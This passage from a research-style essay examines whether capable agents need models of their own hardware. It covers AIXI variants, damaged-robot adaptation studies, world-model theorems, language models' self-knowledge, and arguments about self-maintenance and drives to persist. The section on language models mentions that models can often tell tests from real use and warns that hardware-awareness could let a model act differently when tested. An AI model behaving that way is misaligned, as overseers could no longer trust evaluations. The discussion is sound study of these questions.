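But pain can replace a self-model only for injuries that hurt before they kill. A falling anvil causes no pain until it is too late to move. Breathing pure nitrogen causes no pain and little discomfort, but people avoid it because they know it would suffocate them. Bensinger adds that believing in a soul can be harmful. Some people think that a damaged brain impairs the mind but that death frees it, and an agent with that belief might avoid nonfatal injuries but not fatal ones.

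### Recomputing past choices

Cole Wyeth, who works with Hutter on the theory of AIXI, has proposed a change to AIXI that doesn't depend on pain. It starts from experiments in which surgeons change a person's behaviour by stimulating the brain with electrodes. People can infer from these experiments that their thinking is physical. Wyeth asked whether AIXI could learn something similar if engineers interfered with its processor.

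The answer depends on what AIXI does after action corruption, a physical interference that makes the action carried out differ from the one AIXI chose. The decision rule above doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that AIXI has chosen all its actions. In the simplest extension, AIXI takes the history of actions carried out as given and plans the best continuation. Wyeth compares this to a player who takes over the controller from a clumsy friend. The friend's bad moves show the player how the game responds to those buttons, but not why anyone pressed them.

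Wyeth's version ignores the list of actions carried out. It keeps only the percepts, and works out from the first turn onward what AIXI would have chosen:

$$a^*_t = \pi(a^*_1 e_1 \ldots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1}),$$

where $\pi$ is AIXI's ordinary rule, with some fixed way of breaking ties. It then plans as if these recomputed actions were the ones it had sent.

Suppose a two-armed robot runs AIXI, and an engineer sometimes swaps the signals to its arms by holding a magnet against its processor. A camera shows AIXI which arm moves.

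| Magnet | AIXI chooses | Arm that moves | Simple extension's record | Wyeth's version's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away | Left | Left | Chose left, left arm moved | Chose left, left arm moved |
| Near | Left | Right | Chose right, right arm moved | Chose left, right arm moved |
| Away | Right | Right | Chose right, right arm moved | Chose right, right arm moved |
| Near | Right | Left | Chose left, left arm moved | Chose right, left arm moved |

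In the simple extension's record, each arm always moves when AIXI chooses it, so the magnet appears to do nothing. Wyeth's version records the arms swapping whenever the magnet is near, which is an ordinary regularity of the kind AIXI is very good at finding.

Wyeth proves a theorem about this version. Let $\mu$ be the real environment, and let $f$ be the rule by which interference turns chosen actions into actions carried out. Now imagine a second environment, $\mu_f$, in which nobody touches AIXI's processor, but the world itself changes actions according to $f$. The theorem is that the modified AIXI, with interference, receives any given sequence of percepts in $\mu$ with exactly the same probability as the ordinary AIXI, without interference, does in $\mu_f$. Their expected rewards are therefore equal too:

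$$V(\text{modified AIXI with interference } f \text{ in } \mu) = V(\text{ordinary AIXI in } \mu_f).$$

The modified AIXI treats tampering with its processor like any other rule of its environment. If a program can describe the interference, then $\mu_f$ is among the environments AIXI considers.

Wyeth takes this to mean that the modified AIXI deals with such interference optimally. That is right if AIXI is the standard of optimality, but the theorem doesn't establish that the agent avoids anvils. A version of the theorem holds for any fixed deterministic rule, including a very bad one. It shows that interference with the agent can be treated as part of the environment, but the agent still has to learn about it in time.

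The argument for safety is that AIXI could learn to protect its hardware before anyone gives it an anvil. Suppose engineers warm one chip and an arm slows down, then hold a magnet near another and the arms swap. If AIXI already has a good model of physics, a program that explains these results by the circuits inside the box will be shorter than one that treats each result as a separate exception. The shorter program also predicts that a crushed box will never carry out AIXI's choices again. AIXI then has a strong reason to keep the anvil away from the box, since crushing it may mean zero reward forever.

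AIXI does not need to model the box as the hardware that computes its choices. It models those choices as coming from outside the physical world, and the box as the device that carries them out. Similarly, a drone pilot sitting safely in an office still avoids crashing the drone, because a wrecked drone won't respond to the controls.

Bensinger argues against Xia that AIXI might expect to keep affecting the world by some other route, such as telepathy, once its body is gone. This objection has less force after the tampering, because telepathy would need a separate rule that nothing in AIXI's experience supports. AIXI's preference for short programs therefore now favors predicting death over survival. Still, AIXI has seen only partial damage, so its prediction about total damage is an extrapolation.

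AIXI could also infer too much from the tampering. If the physics of the box determines every movement, AIXI might conclude that its choices have no effect and that it is only watching. Wyeth expects AIXI to avoid this conclusion as long as the box works properly. None of AIXI's hypotheses can simulate its processor exactly, so predicting its movements from physics alone is less accurate than recomputing its choices, which predicts them with certainty.

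The argument needs several assumptions:

- Engineers have already built a very good approximation of AIXI.
- AIXI can observe which actions it carries out.
- It stores its percepts correctly, and recomputes its old choices without error.
- Some program can describe the interference.
- The engineers tamper without doing lasting harm, and do so before AIXI controls anything powerful.
- AIXI's ranking of simple and complex worlds is a sensible one.

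The last assumption matters because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. For prediction alone, changing the language shifts the error bounds only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI lacks this protection, and that an unlucky choice of language can make it misbehave drastically. In a bad enough language, the program in which AIXI survives the anvil could be the shorter one.

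A real machine would also make worse choices than AIXI. If engineers gave it more computing power, it might classify its earlier, worse choices as corrupted and conclude that computing power prevents corruption. Wyeth hasn't been able to prove whether this would happen. The method is better suited to predicting damage than improvement, because an agent can't work out in advance what a much more capable version of itself would choose.

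### Predicting actions and percepts together

Wyeth's change leaves AIXI's choices outside the world it models. Wyeth and Hutter study a more direct way to include them, called joint AIXI. It treats the whole history of actions and percepts as one sequence and predicts all of it with a universal mixture of programs. The agent then has to explain its own actions, just as it explains the weather or the movement of an arm. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this approach fails.

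Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI can fail in a very simple environment, where each action is a 0 or a 1 and the next percept copies it. For some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never converges on this rule, and the total probability it gives to the correct percepts falls towards zero. The total probability that ordinary AIXI gives them stays above a fixed positive level for every sequence of actions.

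Joint AIXI can fail because it uses its actions as evidence about which program is running. A program that predicts the actions well can gain weight even if it is wrong about the percepts. No program can generate the sequence that causes the failure, and Wyeth and Hutter treat the sequence as an adversary's choice. They don't know whether joint AIXI's own decisions would ever produce such a sequence.

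The mixture's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one, because some programs stop. A small correction fixes this by dividing each probability by their total. For example, if the mixture gives 0.6 to the right symbol and 0.1 to the wrong one, dividing both by 0.7 raises them to about 0.86 and 0.14. With this correction at every step, joint AIXI's probability for the correct percept approaches 1 in any computable deterministic environment, even if an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but the question remains open.

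The correction divides away the missing 0.3, which was the probability that the sequence would end, and so assumes that another symbol will come. The corrected agent can still predict endless zeros, but it can no longer represent its death as the end of its percepts. Neither result directly concerns damage. An agent can predict its own actions perfectly in the copying environment without knowing that it runs on a processor.

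Reflective oracles go further and let an agent's hypotheses include the agent itself. This would normally create a paradox, because a program that could look up its own next output could do the opposite and make the answer wrong. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable outputs of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. It can avoid the paradox by answering at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold in the question. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and neither answer is wrong.

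In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) use such oracles to construct a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about that set. They also construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. An ordinary program can approximate all of this ever more closely, but it can't determine when the approximation is close enough.

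An AIXI with a reflective oracle is no longer too complex for its own hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter call this an excellent approach to embeddedness, but with the serious limitation that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to itself. The oracle gives the agent a consistent model of its decisions, but not of the hardware that computes them.

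*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines joint prediction with reflective oracles. Each hypothesis is a whole universe with the agent inside it. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge on the truth. The agent also favours simple universes, and therefore those in which similar agents behave similarly, because one short description then covers several agents.

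This partly answers one of Bensinger's complaints. People can see others die or suffer brain damage and draw conclusions about themselves, but AIXI can't draw direct inferences from an identical machine to itself. An agent that expects similar machines to behave similarly has a basis for such inferences. If the parcel robot saw a forklift crush another robot of the same model, it could take this as evidence about its own future. But the paper applies the idea to cooperation, not to damage. For example, an agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy can cooperate because it expects the copy to make the same choice. The convergence result also covers only the history that the agent actually lives through, so it doesn't guarantee a correct belief about an anvil that the agent never drops.

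### An agent computed by its environment

In 2012, Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, took the opposite route and dropped the separate agent altogether. They first put the agent's program and memory inside the environment, so that it can propose a new version of itself but the environment decides what the next version actually is. They then let the environment do the agent's computing as well. If $\pi_t$ is the content of the agent's part of the world at step $t$, the value of a history is

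$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

Here $\rho$ gives the probability of each next state, $u$ measures how good a history is, and $\gamma_t$ sets how much each step counts. The formula contains no actions, because everything the agent does is part of how the world changes. The only thing left to choose is the initial program $\pi_1$, which the agent's designers pick within a length limit.

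Orseau and Ring give an example in a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its "heart", and $u$ is 1 as long as the heart stays intact. Gliders from outside can destroy it. The best initial program is the one whose heart lasts longest on average, and it may have to learn about its surroundings and dodge the gliders. But $u$ doesn't have to appear anywhere in the program. If a thick wall of cells protected the heart just as well, the formula would give the wall the same value.

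Their answer to whether an agent needs a self-model is therefore that the best agent deals with self-reference to whatever extent is optimal for its environment, which may be not at all. This seems right, but the formula defines the best program without giving any way to find it or showing what it contains. Soares objects that the formula needs a ready-made $\rho$, so it explains little about how an agent should learn about a world that contains it. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

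### Tasks that require self-modification

In all these cases, the agent's hardware matters because damage to it is harmful. Some tasks also require an agent to change its own program. Soares and Benja Fallenstein built Botworld, a simulated grid of robots, to study such tasks. Each robot contains a small computer whose memory is part of the simulated world, and other robots can inspect it.

In *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, Soares describes a Botworld game that has two cells and lasts five steps. A robot called Rob carries cargo worth \$1, and another, Omega, carries cargo worth \$100. Omega will drop its cargo for Rob to collect only if Rob has committed to dropping its own. Omega can't simulate a program as large as AIXItl, so it checks that the first eight slots of Rob's memory hold a simple program that will obviously drop the cargo on the next step and do nothing else. To win, Rob has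 to replace its own program with this one and then restore itself in time to carry Omega's cargo home.

A short program written for the game wins it, but AIXItl never does, however often it plays, because its actions fill only the slot of Rob's memory that holds outgoing commands. Soares considers connecting AIXItl's output to the rest of the memory, but after the first change the robot may no longer be running AIXItl, in which case the proofs about AIXItl's performance would no longer apply.

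One commenter found a workaround in which AIXItl runs as a protected inner program. AIXItl writes a temporary program for the robot, lets that program run, and then reloads itself from a backup. It would treat the temporary program as an ordinary action. This weakens the claim that a machine running AIXItl can't rewrite its own code, although the agent would still not understand that losing the backup would destroy it. Soares accepts that some variant might win, but the game does establish his remaining point that AIXItl isn't the best possible agent of its size once it has to operate inside the world.

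AIXItl might learn that Omega rewards robots with a certain pattern in their memory, but it would still lose because it can't write that pattern. A better self-model wouldn't give it access to the other seven slots.

Soares's Heating Up game is closer to a problem that real machines could have. An agent can take one prize from a box, for a reward of 1, or do a very long calculation to crack the box open and take ten. The box contains a thermometer, and if the agent gives off too much heat, the box destroys all the prizes. The agent therefore has to consider how its thinking affects the temperature before deciding how much to think. AIXItl can't consider thinking less, because its rule makes it search its entire list of programs every time.

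### Must the agent represent its hardware, or only the effects of damage?

To avoid the anvil, an agent needs to represent a connection between the state of an object and what happens to its choices or rewards. For a single known danger, a rule such as "never hit the grey box" is enough. For a wide range of unfamiliar dangers, the agent needs something like the model that Wyeth's version of AIXI would build, which covers the chips, the wiring and the effects of heat and magnets. That is an explicit model of the agent's own hardware, since AIXI can use it to predict the effects of an anvil it hasn't dropped. But the model doesn't include the belief that the hardware produces the agent's choices.

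The argument from competence to self-protection includes the claim that an agent's model must cover the agent's own substrate. AIXI supports a weaker version of this claim. If an agent can damage its processor and nobody else prevents it, the agent has to represent the processor as something it must not break, but it doesn't have to recognise the processor as itself.

Knowing only the effects of damage has limits, though. Wyeth's method detects interference by comparing what AIXI would have chosen with what it saw itself do. If a fault changes the stored percepts rather than the actions, AIXI recomputes its choices from a false record, and the comparison may reveal nothing. An engineer would check for this by comparing the memory with a backup, but an agent would think to do so only if it had some idea that its memories depend on a chip that can fail. The Heating Up game also requires an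 agent to connect its thinking with the heat of a particular machine, even when nothing is broken.

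## When do robots and learning agents benefit from a model of their own bodies?

The case for giving AIXI a model of its hardware rests on thought experiments, but researchers can break a real robot's leg and measure what happens. Some damaged robots have recovered by working out what had changed in their bodies, and others by trying different movements until one worked.

### Two ways to recover from a broken leg

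In *Resilient Machines* (2006), Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson describe a four-legged robot that starts without a model of its shape. It has eight motorised joints, a sensor on each joint and two tilt sensors. The robot makes a random movement, records how its body tilts, and generates 15 candidate models, each a small simulation of how its limbs might fit together. It then looks for the movement for which their predictions differ most, because a movement with the same predicted result in every model wouldn't help tell them apart. It performs that movement, improves the candidates to fit the new data, and repeats the process. After 16 movements, it uses the most accurate model to plan how to walk.

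In 30 runs, the robot found the correct arrangement of limbs 13 times. Two comparison methods that made the same number of movements, chosen at random, succeeded 7 and 8 times. Bongard and colleagues then removed the lower part of one leg, leaving 9.7 cm. Starting from its best earlier model, the robot estimated the new length with an average error of 2.2 cm, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 cm for the random methods. It planned a new gait in simulation and kept moving forward.

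Even with well-chosen movements, the robot got its own shape wrong in 17 of the 30 runs before the damage. After the damage, it re-estimated only the sizes of its limbs, so it could recognise a shortened leg but not one reattached in the wrong place. The evidence that it could walk again is weaker than the evidence that it could diagnose the damage, because the figures after damage measure the model's accuracy, and the walking is illustrated with an example gait.

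Bongard wanted to keep the number of physical movements low. Earlier robots had needed hundreds or thousands of trials to recover, and he told Scientific American that a planetary rover learning this way "may damage itself further or fall off a cliff".

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) showed that trial and error could be much faster, without first diagnosing the damage. Their six-legged robot had 18 motors. Before it walked, a computer spent about two weeks running 40 million simulated trials to find fast gaits of many kinds, classified by how long each leg stays on the ground. This produced a map of about 13,000 gaits with a predicted speed for each.

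When the robot slows down, it tests a gait that looks fast or whose speed is uncertain, and then revises its predictions for similar gaits. After one test of gait $g$, its prediction for another gait $x$ is

$$\mu(x) = s(x) + w(x,g)\,\big[v(g) - s(g)\big],$$

where $s$ is a gait's speed in simulation, $v$ is its measured speed, and the weight $w$ falls from nearly 1 for very similar gaits towards 0 for very different ones. Suppose a gait that should reach 0.30 metres per second manages only 0.05. A similar gait with a simulated speed of 0.28 and a weight of 0.8 then drops to 0.08, so the robot will probably not test it. One failure can rule out a whole family of gaits that rely on the missing leg. The search ends when a tested gait reaches 90 per cent of the best speed the robot still predicts for any gait.

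| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | Gait found by search (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

These are median speeds from 240 runs. In the four conditions with a damaged or missing leg, the search typically took 66 seconds and eight trials. Cully and colleagues also tested a robotic arm with 14 kinds of joint damage, and it usually found a way to reach its target in under 30 seconds.

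The map of 13,000 gaits is an explicit, though narrow, model of the robot's body. The gaits came from a simulation of that body, and the robot uses them to predict the results of movements it hasn't tried. The result therefore isn't evidence that a robot can do without a body model. The robot also needed the map, because Cully and colleagues found no working gait when they ran a standard search over all 36 of the gait's parameters without it.

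The robot never learned which leg was missing, so it couldn't have told a technician what to replace or predicted whether it could still carry a parcel. The method also needs some of the intact robot's gaits to keep working after the damage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) points out, about a closely related method, that this condition is met mainly by complex robots such as humanoids and robots with many legs. A two-wheeled robot that loses a wheel has no other way of moving that still works.

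### Recent self-models

Later robots learned models of their bodies from cameras. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021) describes a model of a robot's whole shape that works with many tasks and motion planners. Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, needed only brief video of a robot moving to learn a model of its body. According to *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a humanoid can pick out its own body among several others by matching what it sees with readings from its joints. However, Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, found that blur, noise and cluttered backgrounds significantly degrade such models, though cleaning up the images restored nearly all the lost performance.

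Farghdani, Patel and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots*, used a single low-cost motion sensor to identify which leg links a damaged six-legged robot still has. Their method records a 1 or 0 for each link, depending on whether it is present, and a link can be present only if the links above it are. With three links per leg, each leg has four possible states, which gives $4^6 = 4{,}096$ possible bodies. The robot walks with its normal gait because random test movements could damage it further. The sensor records how the robot's body turns as it walks, and the method then searches for the simulated body that would have turned in the same way. This takes less than ten minutes.

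A robot can need a self-model for sensing as well as movement. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues, 2026) describes a soft robot wrist made from six flexible plastic tubes. A camera inside records how the wrist bends, and a model of the tubes uses the bend to estimate the force on the wrist. A cut or burn makes a tube bend differently under the same force, so the old model gives wrong estimates, which a search for better movements wouldn't correct.

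Their system starts with 30 models of tubes in different conditions and finds the weighted mixture that best fits new data. For a single damaged tube, this takes 37 seconds, including 30 to collect data, and reduces the sensing error by an average of 87 per cent. In another test, a robot arm used the wrist to follow a curved surface by touch alone. The undamaged wrist stayed in contact for 85 per cent of the path. After the researchers burned one tube and cut another, the wrist lost the surface before the end when it used the old model, but an updated model restored contact to 85 per cent of the path.

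Preparing for this took about six hours of recordings from tubes in various conditions, and the system needs a force sensor or a known weight as a reference while it adapts. Even repairs can make a body model out of date. When Avtges and colleagues glued cut tubes back together, the tubes' stiffness changed by about 9 per cent, some becoming stiffer and others softer.

*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of robots with and without a body model. It compared four controllers for a four-legged robot. One received the true description of the robot's body. Two estimated that description from recent movements, one as explicit quantities and the other in a compressed form. The fourth chose actions directly from recent movements. Both controllers that estimated the description performed nearly as well as the one that received it, and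 they identified the body within half a second. The fourth generally did worse.

*LocoFormer* (2025) is the best evidence that a robot can adapt to changes in its body without a separate model of it. It is a single walking controller that adapts to different robots through a long memory of recent movements. When researchers locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forward at first but was walking on three legs after two or three seconds. When they cut off its lower legs, which had never happened in training, it learned to walk on its knees within tens of seconds. The controller's memory may well contain information about the robot's body, though.

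### Do competent agents have to contain a model?

These experiments show that body models can help, but not that a competent agent must have one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that does well enough at a sufficiently varied set of long tasks must have learned a model of how its environment responds to its actions.

Their agent is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and gives the next action. A goal is a sequence of steps, or a choice between several sequences. The agent is competent if, for every goal with at most $n$ steps, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Let $P$ be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Then anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ with

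$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose the parcel robot's gripper holds one kind of box 70 per cent of the time. An experimenter asks the robot to try the grip ten times and lets it win either by succeeding at most $r$ times or by succeeding more than $r$ times. The robot must commit to one of these with its first action. If $r$ is 6, "more than six" is the better bet, with a 65 per cent chance. If $r$ is 7, "at most seven" is better, with a 62 per cent chance. A robot that bets well therefore switches to "at most" when $r$ reaches 7, and the experimenter can infer that the grip works about seven times in ten. More attempts give a finer estimate. With $\delta = 0.1$, the error bound for an event with a 5 per cent probability is 3.3 percentage points at $n = 100$ and 1 point at $n = 1{,}000$.

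The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent observes them fully.
- The probabilities never change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions.
- The agent has at least two actions and doesn't choose between them at random.

Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only at goals it must achieve on the next step, an observer can learn nothing about the probabilities from its choices. To pick up one box, the robot needs to know which of two grips is more likely to work, but not how likely either is.

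Other researchers have since relaxed some of the assumptions. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires good performance only on average over a set of test goals, and allows the agent to make random choices. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that can't fully observe their environment. This extension defines goals by the environment's true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, the result no longer holds. For example, a robot whose only goal is to keep its warning lights off may not need to model wear that doesn't trigger them.

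This result is stronger than the theorems about regulators because the observer recovers the environment's actual probabilities. In the theorem of Virgo and colleagues, the observer's choices help determine what the agent "believes". But Richens and colleagues note that their proof doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. The proof shows that the agent's choices contain the information, but an explicit model requires more than that.

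### Does the theorem cover the agent's own body?

Richens and colleagues' agent is dualistic, so nothing in its environment can change how it chooses. The theorem can still cover much of a robot's body, because the gripper, joints and battery can count as part of the environment, as they do in the grip example. Only the processor that computes the robot's choices remains outside the environment.

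Adding the processor to the environment's state would conflict with the theorem's assumptions. If an anvil crushes the processor, the robot cannot restore it, so some states are no longer reachable. The betting argument also requires that the robot can repeat an event many times, but it cannot repeat the crushing of its own processor.

A worn gear causes a similar problem. If the state leaves out the wear, the probability of a successful lift changes over time, which the theorem doesn't allow. If the state includes the wear, the robot can't return to the state in which the gear was new, which also violates the theorem's assumptions. The assumptions can hold if the robot can call a technician to replace the gear. The theorem therefore applies best to damage that someone can reverse. A competent agent may still need to represent fatal damage, but showing this would take a different argument.

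The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an agent models rare failures. With $n = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound for an event with a probability of one in a thousand is about 0.47 percentage points, nearly five times the event's probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence while treating that failure as impossible. More generally, Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must represent a distinction its goals never test. If technicians replace every gear long before it wears out, the parcel robot's work never tests whether it knows about gear wear.

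These theorems better fit an unannounced change to the body. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that must work out from experience which environment they are in. Such an agent must keep what it knows about its situation in memory, because it has no other source for it. A robot with a newly locked knee is in this position, which may explain why a long memory was enough for LocoFormer.

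Predicting the world also differs from predicting oneself. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish models of how observations depend on actions, how the agent's actions depend on observations, and what the agent and environment do together. Having one doesn't guarantee having the others. Their example can be pictured as a coin under a cup. The agent either tosses the coin again or leaves it, then gets an unreliable glimpse of it. A model that covers every possible series of actions needs infinitely many states, because each extra glimpse between tosses can change the probabilities. But if the agent always tosses again after one or two glimpses, a model of what actually happens needs only a few states.

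A robot that has learned only from routine work might predict perfectly what happens during that work and still have no information about what would happen if it lifted a crate in an unfamiliar way. An explicit body model has to cover such untried movements, so practice at the usual tasks may not be enough to produce one.

### What language models know about their hardware

Language models have a fair amount of information about their role and training. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a test in which a model is told to reply in German if it is an AI and in English if it isn't, and some models correctly reply in German. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) summarises evidence that models can often distinguish a test from real use. Some can also describe habits they acquired in training, such as writing insecure code, without having been trained to describe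 them.

*Do You Feel Dizzy?* (2026) reports that language models have little information about the hardware and software that run them. Operators often store a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with fewer digits to save memory, which can make its answers worse. The study gave two families of models a component that detects the numerical precision of their computations. The models could then identify the precision correctly 99.9 and 98.9 per cent of the time across nine number formats, without a significant loss of performance in mathematics. These figures apply only to the computing software for which the component was calibrated.

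The models didn't get better at anything else, because the researchers trained them only to report their precision. As a next step, they propose letting a model judge how its condition affects its abilities. For example, a model running at low precision might check its arithmetic with a calculator. They also warn that a model could use the same information to behave differently in tests than in real use.

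Language models have already benefited from recognising a different kind of limit, the limit of their knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers trained models to recognise and decline questions they couldn't answer. The models may do this with circuits that track which subjects they have information about, without examining their own computations as they happen. A model could have this self-model of its knowledge without any information about the chips it runs on. Nayebi's point about untested distinctions may help explain the difference, since ordinary training often tests a model's knowledge but seldom includes tasks that depend on information about its numerical precision.

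### When is a body model worth having?

The most obvious reason to have a body model is to cope with new kinds of damage, because a fixed list of responses covers only the faults that engineers expected. A separate model isn't always necessary for this, since LocoFormer learned to walk on its knees without one. A model helps more when a robot has to do several different things with its changed body. If the parcel robot knows that its left wrist can no longer turn, it can work out which shelves it can reach, which boxes it can lift and what to tell the technician. With trial and error alone, it would have to start again for each task. *PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) shows how useful an accurate description of the body can be. Its walking controller reads a file that lists a robot's joints and links, and in simulation it can control robots with unfamiliar bodies without retraining.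 The file would be much less useful if it still listed a leg that the robot had lost.

Delayed effects are a stronger reason, because a trial reveals only the effects that occur during it. Cully's robot judges a gait by a short test of its speed. A fast gait scores well even if it rubs a cable against the frame and will cut through the cable in an hour. To reject that gait, the robot has to predict how the cable will wear, or remember a rule from someone who has predicted it. A robot that needs to succeed only on its next step can ignore the cable, which matches the exception for short-sighted agents.

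A model is also valuable when failures are too dangerous to learn from, as with Bongard's rover near a cliff, because the robot can test a movement in simulation first. But learning the model may also be risky. Bongard's robot deliberately chose movements for which its candidate models predicted different results, and on a cliff edge such a movement might destroy the robot. Farghdani's robot learns from its normal gait instead, though even that could tip over a robot that has just lost two legs. If the first failure would destroy the robot, it needs the relevant part of the model beforehand, either from its engineers or from experience with milder damage.

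## Must the agent do its own upkeep?

A robot can detect which of its gears has worn out and still rely on a technician to replace it. People do nearly all of the upkeep for most competent machines. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mention AI agents that wrote a 100,000-line C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, with little human guidance. Such agents run on computers that a human operator provides and other people power, cool and repair.

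This is a counterexample to the claim that a competent agent must maintain itself. Giving the agent its own income wouldn't change much. Qu and colleagues describe a possible "self-sovereign" agent that earns money, pays for its own computing and moves between hosts. It would still rent servers that other people look after, so it would maintain itself only by paying them to do the work.

In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini (2025) contrasts bacteria, which process energy for themselves, with viruses, which are inert until they enter a cell and use its machinery. Hossaini reserves agency, in the sense of making independent and self-interested decisions, for things that sustain themselves as bacteria do. The agents that wrote the compiler don't meet this definition, but they still wrote it, so the definition can't show that competence needs self-maintenance.

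### Counting the maintainers as part of the agent

A defender of the claim can reply that the real agent includes the people who maintain it. A neuron doesn't find its own food either. It relies on the gut, the liver and the heart, and the parcel robot's processor might rely on technicians in the same way. The robot's work even earns the money that pays the technicians who keep it working, which forms a loop like those in living things. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, by Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, offers some support for drawing the boundary this way, since it lets the self grow to include other agents.

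Counting the robot and its technicians as one self-maintaining agent saves the claim but makes it nearly empty, because a bridge and the crew that paints it also form a system that maintains itself. The technicians also depend less on the robot than a liver does on a brain, since they can scrap it, install another model and carry on. If the self-maintaining agent is the company, then the company, rather than the robot, has a reason to protect itself, and it might do so by getting rid of the robot.

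An agent must do only the upkeep that nobody else can do in time. The parcel robot drives itself to the charger because sending a person each time would be wasteful, and a rover on Mars has to manage its own temperature because no technician can reach it. Even then, a space agency could send three cheap rovers and accept losing one. How much of its own upkeep an agent must do therefore depends on distance, speed and cost.

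### Opponents that adapt

The essay that ties robust agency to an actively maintained self gives a reason to expect delegation to fail eventually. It starts with contests in which opponents learn. Predators and prey deceive each other, and trading programs try to predict and bait one another, so a strategy that works now may later fail. Thinking uses up time and energy, but an agent can lose more by thinking too little. The essay argues that there must be a self to bear these losses and weigh them. It adds that an agent that adapts over long periods must keep changing its learned parameters, and that these changes need something stable to organise around.

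This argument is about competence, and copying doesn't fully answer it. If a rival has found a weakness in a trading program, the program's copies and last week's backup have the same weakness. The program has to change, but its owners' engineers can change it unless the rival adapts faster than they can work. If the owners give the program a budget and include both the price of computing and the expected profit in its objective, it can also weigh one against the other without having a stake in its own survival.

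A trading program could update its own parameters every second and still rely on the data centre's staff to replace every failed fan. The essay predicts that narrow systems such as AlphaGo, which only plays Go, can do without a maintained self, but that this will be hard for general systems. One could test this by giving two identical learning agents the same adaptive opponents, with one agent controlling its own updates and engineers controlling the other's. The essay offers no such experiment.

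### From vulnerability to a drive to persist

Christov-Moore and colleagues start from the fact that the world can damage an agent. They define their terms for an agent that consists of sensors, actuators and a policy, the rule by which it chooses what to do:

- Sensitivity is the ability of states of the world to change the agent's sensors, actuators or policy directly.
- A terminal state is one from which the agent can reach no other state, whatever it does.
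- Integrity is the agent's ability to avoid terminal states, given the present condition of its parts.
- Vulnerability is the extent to which changes in those parts make a terminal state more likely.

The parcel robot is sensitive to dust if dust dims its camera, and also vulnerable to dust if the dim camera makes it more likely to roll off the loading dock. Christov-Moore and colleagues don't think engineers should simply remove sensitivity, because an agent that the world can change deeply can also adapt deeply, as a person does when learning to use an artificial limb.

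They then say that an embodied agent's fundamental drive is to persist, citing the philosopher Spinoza and the theory of autopoiesis. Such a drive doesn't follow from vulnerability, because the parcel robot can break whether or not anything in it tends to prevent that. The drive has to come from somewhere else, such as evolution or an engineer.

An agent with this drive needs many ways out of trouble, so Christov-Moore and colleagues propose that it should seek empowerment, a measure of how much its actions determine what happens later. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, writes the quantity as

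$$I(S;A) = H(S) - H(S \mid A),$$

where $A$ is the agent's action, $S$ is the state that results, and $H$ is entropy. The first term is large if many different states might follow. The second is large if the result remains unpredictable to someone who knows the action.

Suppose the parcel robot picks one of four aisles at random. If it always reaches the aisle it picks, the value is 2 bits. If its steering fails and it ends up in a random aisle, both terms are 2 bits, so the value is zero. The value is also zero if the battery dies, because then only one state can follow. Strictly, empowerment is the highest value the agent could achieve by changing how it picks, but some researchers use the value for its actual behaviour. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) do this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, and illustrate empowerment with two agents in locked rooms, where the one with a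 key has more empowerment even if it never leaves.

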